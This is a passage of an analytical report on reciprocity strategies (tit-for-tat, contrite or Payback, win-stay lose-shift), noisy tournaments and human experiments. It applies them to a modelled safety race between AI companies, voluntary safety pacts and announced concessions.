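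*It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022) describes a fourth rule, the Payback strategy, under which an offender compensates its victim by cooperating while the victim defects. The paper presents it as an often-neglected alternative to tit-for-tat. Payback is the same rule as contrite tit-for-tat, since the two descriptions give the same move in every situation.

In the table, two players who follow the same rule are cooperating (C) when A defects (D) by accident in round 3.

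| Rule | Player | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A | **D** | C | D | C |
| | B | C | D | C | D |
| Generous, if B forgives at once | A | **D** | C | C | C |
| | B | C | C | C | C |
| Contrite, or Payback | A | **D** | C | C | C |
| | B | C | D | C | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | A | **D** | D | C | C |
| | B | C | D | C | C |

Generosity leaves the victim with a loss, whereas the Payback strategy lets the victim recover it. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both players suffer one round of mutual defection.

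### How much to forgive

A generous player wants to forgive as often as possible without making defection profitable. Let *q* be the share of defections it forgives, and suppose the game is long enough that the players value later rounds as much as early ones. *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are again the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs.

A rival that always defects gets *T* when the generous player forgives and *P* when it does not. Cooperation pays the rival at least as much if

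*qT* + (1 − *q*)*P* ≤ *R*, or *q* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

A rival that defects once and then cooperates gains *T* − *R*. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − *q*, which costs it *R* − *S*. This plan fails if

(1 − *q*)(*R* − *S*) ≥ *T* − *R*, or *q* ≤ 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*)

The standard formula for generosity takes the smaller of the two limits. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are 1/2 and 1/3, so a player can safely forgive one defection in three. An echo between two such players lasts two retaliations on average. If they forgave only one defection in ten, it would last nine.

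With the Deadlock payoffs of a single round of the race (*T* = 2.4, *R* = 1, *P* = 2, *S* = 0.6), both limits on the probability of forgiving are −2.5. A probability can't be negative, so even a company that never forgives can't make safe play worthwhile. Any reason to play Safe has to come from the prize and the setback risk, which the formula leaves out.

### Tournaments with noise

Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested these rules in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They reran Axelrod's second tournament with its 63 original programs, but gave each move a 1% chance of switching to its opposite. Games lasted 151 moves on average. They then measured each new rule's score against the 63 programs.

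| Rule | Result against the original programs |
|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 10% | Better than all 63 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Better than all but 5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, forgiving 10% | Worse than 48 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Worse than 55 |

Generosity did best because it can end an echo whichever player made the mistake. Contrition corrects only a player's own mistakes. If an ordinary tit-for-tat player defects by mistake against a contrite player, the contrite player retaliates, the other copies the retaliation, and the echo continues until another error ends it.

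The ranking changed as successful rules became more common. After 2,000 generations, contrite tit-for-tat made up 97% of the population, because most of its remaining opponents could correct their own mistakes. Both versions of win-stay, lose-shift had fallen below one in a million of the population by the hundredth generation.

This contradicts the evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993). The results differ mainly because the earlier simulations included only rules based on the previous round, while many tournament programs were more elaborate and some exploited lenient players. A constant defector facing win-stay, lose-shift alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1. Its average is 3, the same as under mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to change.

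In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod describes a game in which one player was too forgiving. At a conference in 1988, he had an American security expert and a Soviet one play a prisoner's dilemma in which one move in six, on average, came out wrong. The American defected six times in nine moves and the Soviet player four times. The Soviet player thought most of the American's defections were errors, but she had defected deliberately because she expected him to forgive her. She scored 25 and he scored 15. If both had used contrite tit-for-tat with the same errors, they would have scored 27 and 22.

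### What people do when mistakes are possible

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reports a larger experiment with 384 people. Players could give up 2 points to give their partner between 3 and 8 points, and each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. In most treatments, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players knew when it had reversed their own choice but not their partner's.

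The comparison below covers treatments in which cooperation can be an equilibrium. The figures without errors include earlier experiments.

| | With errors | Without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Returned to cooperation after it had broken down | 18–33% | 6–28% |
| Used a strategy that looks back more than one round | 65% | 28% |

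The main change was that people waited longer before retaliating. Many used rules such as tit-for-two-tats, under which a player defects only after their partner has defected twice in a row. If one move in eight is wrong, a partner who means to cooperate will defect twice in a row only one time in 64.

The successful strategies were lenient, but leniency does well only if enough other people cooperate. In the treatment with the smallest benefit from cooperation, constant defection was the most common strategy and earned the most. FORRT's replication atlas lists one successful replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, from 2016. The replication supports the paper's central result but does not necessarily confirm how many people used each strategy.

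Bigoni and colleagues reanalysed the same data. They were puzzled that people seemed to use tit-for-tat, which is not an equilibrium in any of these games, and thought some of those people might be using Payback. When they limited their statistical program to four strategies, it classified 27% to 48% of players in the noisy treatments as tit-for-tat players. After they added Payback, it classified 14% to 31% as tit-for-tat players and 13% to 31% as Payback players.

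The evidence that people were repaying one another is modest. The classification fitted the data about equally well when Payback replaced tit-for-tat. With the full list of strategies, Payback's share in the noisy treatments was only 7% to 15%. In the treatment with the largest benefit and the most errors, the lenient strategies together made up about 50%, compared with 15% for Payback.

The theoretical case is stronger. In that treatment, two Payback players would earn 38.8 points per game, two tit-for-tat players 30.6, and two players who never forgive 19.6. Bigoni and colleagues also found that Payback is an equilibrium even in the treatment with the smallest benefit, where Fudenberg and colleagues had written that constant defection was the only one. This report's own calculation from the payoffs supports that finding. Two Payback players expect 6.47 points each, and a player who deliberately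 defects once and then repays expects 6.42. The margin is very thin, but it shows that repayment can sustain cooperation even there.

### Repaying half a step

A player who forgives a defection in the prisoner's dilemma loses a few points, but a company that forgives one in the race can lose the whole prize. Suppose both companies are playing Safe and Company A plays Unsafe in round 3. If Company B forgives this and both play Safe from then on, B stays half a step behind until the race ends.

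One round of repayment restores the tie. In round 4, A plays Safe while B plays Unsafe, and from round 5 both play Safe.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | S | S | **U** | S | S | S | S | S | S |
| Company B | S | S | S | **U** | S | S | S | S | S |
| A's lead in steps | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each company earns 10 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. Each has played Unsafe once in nine rounds, so at a maximum risk of 0.9 its setback risk is 10% and its expected payoff is 54. The next table compares this payoff with those from other responses to the same slip. All the figures are calculated from the rules of the race.

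| What follows A's slip, at *p* = 0.9 | A, nine rounds | B, nine rounds | A, average over race lengths | B, average over race lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B forgives | 99.4 | 8.6 | 97.4 | 8.6 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 89.1 | 9.6 | 85.3 | 9.6 |
| A repays | 54 | 54 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Both copy each other | 68.0 | 11.6 | 56.8 | 24.5 |
| A refuses, and both play Unsafe to the end | 34.9 | 14.6 | 38.6 | 14.6 |

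Forgiveness restores safe play, but A wins the race because of its own mistake. Win-stay, lose-shift has the same flaw, because both companies advance equally in round 4 and the gap remains. For this row, both companies follow the prisoner's dilemma version of the rule, since a version based on the race's own round payoffs would keep them both playing Unsafe.

A would rather be forgiven without repaying, so it will repay only if B would otherwise keep playing Unsafe. B's threat to do so is credible because, if A keeps racing, B earns 2 in each later round by playing Unsafe and only 0.6 by playing Safe. A company that loses the race also faces no setback risk. Under this threat, with a maximum risk of 0.9, A expects a payoff of 54 if it repays and 34.9 if it never does.

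At lower risk levels, A does better by refusing to repay. In a nine-round race, repaying is better only if the maximum risk is above about 0.67. Averaged over all race lengths, that threshold is about 0.72. At a maximum risk of 0.6, A expects a payoff of 56 from repaying but 62 from keeping its lead and matching B's Unsafe moves.

B also cannot demand more than it lost. If it insisted on two Unsafe rounds while A played Safe, B would finish half a step ahead and A would earn only 9.6, less than it would get by refusing altogether.

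### Mistakes made on purpose

Under a rule that accepts repayment, nobody needs to establish whether the first Unsafe move was an accident, because the offender owes half a step either way. This is an advantage over generosity, which rewards a company for disguising a deliberate move as an accident.

But a company can exploit repayment too. If A repays in round 4, plays Unsafe again in round 5, repays in round 6 and keeps alternating, its moves are the same as in an echo. It averages 56.8, compared with 53.0 if it had stayed safe after the first repayment. If the race ends just after one of A's Unsafe moves, B never gets the chance to catch up.

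A can do better still by planning ahead. If it stays safe for four rounds, makes its first "mistake" in round 5, and alternates from then on, it averages about 66.8 against a rival that accepts repayment, compared with 59 for honest safe play. The Payback strategy is therefore not an equilibrium in the race even at a maximum risk of 0.9, although it is one in all the prisoner's dilemmas that Bigoni and colleagues examined.

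B could respond by keeping a longer record. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, discuss a strategy called CURE, which defects only when the other player's total defections exceed its own by more than a set number. If that number is zero, CURE is the same as the catch-up rule in the race. Zhang and colleagues found that CURE recovers quickly from errors. But it stops responding to an offence once the totals are equal, so it does not stop a rival from offending repeatedly. To stop that, B would need to count A's offences as well as the gap, and after several offences refuse to return to safe play or impose some other penalty.

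### Voluntary pacts

A company can agree in advance to such a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds this option to the short version of the 2019 race. Before two companies race, each decides whether to join a pact to play Safe in every round. Neither acts as proposer, and the pact takes effect only if both join.

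| Type of company | Joins | With a pact | Without a pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Plays Safe and sanctions a partner that plays Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Free-rider | Yes | Plays Safe but never sanctions | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open racer | No | No pact forms | Unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | No pact forms | Safe |

These labels are plain-language versions of the paper's. A company that refuses to join may play Unsafe without penalty. If a company joins and then plays Unsafe, an enforcer slows it down, which also slows the enforcer somewhat.

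The pact's main strength is that a company loses nothing by offering it. An enforcer that meets an open racer sees that no pact has formed and plays Unsafe from the start, so it does exactly as well as its rival, whereas a CS company facing AU falls behind. When two enforcers meet, both play Safe. One enforcer in a population of open racers therefore earns as much as everyone else, and two can earn more.

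If the prize outweighs the round payoffs, enforcers are risk-dominant over open racers when

*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*) × *sB*/2*W*, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*

This condition follows from the payoffs in the model. At an Unsafe speed of 1.5, the threshold is 0.33, the same point at which mutual safety becomes better for the companies. AS beats AU only above 0.78. The pact removes the gap between 0.33 and 0.78 for companies that refuse openly, however weak the sanction.

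Against a cheat, however, the outcome depends on how much the sanction slows the enforcer. Suppose it slows the cheat by 1 and the enforcer by only 0.3. The cheat then moves at 0.5 and the enforcer at 0.7, so the cheat loses. If the sanction also slows the enforcer by 1, the enforcer stops and the cheat still wins. The next table shows the maximum risk above which sanctioning companies beat each kind of unsafe company, calculated in the same way.

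| Loss of speed: enforcer, offender | Sanctions on everyone who plays Unsafe | Pact, against open racers | Pact, against cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 1 | Any risk | 0.33 | Any risk |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

When sanctions place a light burden on enforcers, the pact avoids over-regulation because companies facing a low risk can decline to join. When the burden is heavy, the pact does better in the lower part of the dilemma zone because enforcers can resist open racers without sanctioning anyone. Simulations by Han and colleagues show both advantages, but they also show cheats surviving when the burden is heavy.

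As in the earlier models, harm to outsiders would weaken the case for letting companies opt out. The pact is also vulnerable to free-riders, who can replace enforcers by chance, as AS can, and leave it undefended. In a second version, companies still choose whether to join, but an outside institution punishes cheats, so enforcers are no longer needed.

A pact that takes effect for all its members at once would spare them from waiting for each other to go first, provided they can detect and punish cheating. Anthropic's commitments that depend on what its competitors do resemble an offer to join such a pact.

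In the experimental race, a pact could also make repayment safer. It could require A to give up half a step of progress after a slip, for example by pausing work for half a round, instead of letting B play Unsafe in return. The companies would then be level again after one Unsafe move instead of two. In a nine-round race at a maximum risk of 0.9, A would expect 54.4 and B 58.6, compared with 54 each under ordinary repayment.

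### Announced concessions

A pact needs both companies to agree before either changes its behaviour. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin without agreement, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small concession, invites the other to reciprocate, and carries out the concession on schedule even if the other has promised nothing in return. It then makes further concessions, larger ones if the other side reciprocates. It keeps enough strength to defend itself throughout, and answers any attempt to exploit it with a limited response.

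The best-known example is from June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The sequence fits Osgood's proposal, but the treaty might have come without the announcement. The countries had been negotiating a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the previous autumn.

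Laboratory experiments offer better evidence about the effect of announcing cooperation. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s, many of them by the psychologist Svenn Lindskold, generally found that people cooperated more when a partner announced cooperative moves and then made them. But the partner was often a program with preset moves, and the stakes were small.

Osgood's method is hard to apply to the race because the smallest possible concession, half a step, is enough to decide who wins the prize. Suppose two CAS companies have both played Unsafe for four rounds at a maximum risk of 0.6. The table gives their expected payoffs in a nine-round race, calculated from the rules.

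| From round 5 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep playing Unsafe | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| A switches to Safe, and B follows one round later | 12.6 | 76.3 |
| A switches first, then B lets A catch up | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| A announces the switch, and both switch together | 46.2 | 46.2 |

If A concedes without announcing it, the lock-in ends, but A loses more than half of its expected payoff. If A announces the concession, B can switch in the same round, so neither falls behind. B is still tempted to wait one round, because it would then win the race, with an expected payoff of 76.3. B has a reason to respond on time only if it could otherwise lose A's later cooperation or face a penalty agreed in advance.

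At a maximum risk of 0.9, even the silent concession helps both companies, raising A's expected payoff from 6.8 to 12.6 and B's from 6.8 to 57.2. A gains only because the loser of the race is exempt from setbacks.

Actual AI companies can make smaller concessions than a company in the modelled race can. One could publish its test results or give an outside evaluator access before it considered delaying a product. Such steps would be closer to what Osgood proposed, but they would put less pressure on a rival to respond.

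### When the rivals disagree about what happened

Repayment works only if both sides know who owes whom. Suppose both companies follow the Payback strategy and play Safe in round 3, but B receives a false report that A played Unsafe. B plays Unsafe in round 4 to collect what it thinks A owes. A has done nothing wrong, so it sees an unprovoked offence and plays Unsafe in round 5. B, which thought the matter was settled, takes this as a new offence. They are now in the same echo as two CS companies.

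Generous tit-for-tat works better after a false report because it forgives some fraction of offences, real or imagined, so the cycle of retaliation eventually ends. In a prisoner's dilemma, two win-stay, lose-shift players also recover, after two bad rounds. Neither rule would restore the half step that the victim of a real offence loses in the race.

A public record of each company's position would solve much of this problem. If B could see that the companies were still level after round 3, it would know that the report was false. A company that responded to the verified gap, rather than to reports about its rival's last move, would have no reason to retaliate. But if each company kept a private record, one wrong entry could set off endless attempts to catch up.

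Waiting for confirmation can also help, but it becomes more dangerous as the race goes on. If A plays Unsafe in round 3, B can spend round 4 checking the report and still catch up in round 5, before the race can end. Later, each round of waiting carries a 20% chance that the race ends while B is behind. Tit-for-two-tats is an extreme case of this problem because it never responds to a single offence, even though a single offence is enough to win the race.

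Transparency about moves can calm a race or speed up retaliation, depending on how the companies respond. Players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han could see all of their opponent's moves and still played Unsafe more than half the time. Showing companies more of their rivals' moves is unlikely to stop a cycle if the companies only copy them.

Knowing why a move happened might help more. A company that reports its own lapse, explains the cause and gives up the progress it gained makes retaliation unnecessary. An explanation alone would invite exploitation like the American player's in 1988, so a rival has good reason to wait for repayment before accepting the apology.

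Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency and commitment among the measures to test in future experiments. In a race with computer-made errors, researchers could tell the opponent about the error half the time. In some races, they could also let the player who benefited give back the half step. If opponents retaliated less after learning of the error, information alone would help. If they retaliated less only when the player gave back the half step, the lost ground would matter more to them than the intention behind the move.
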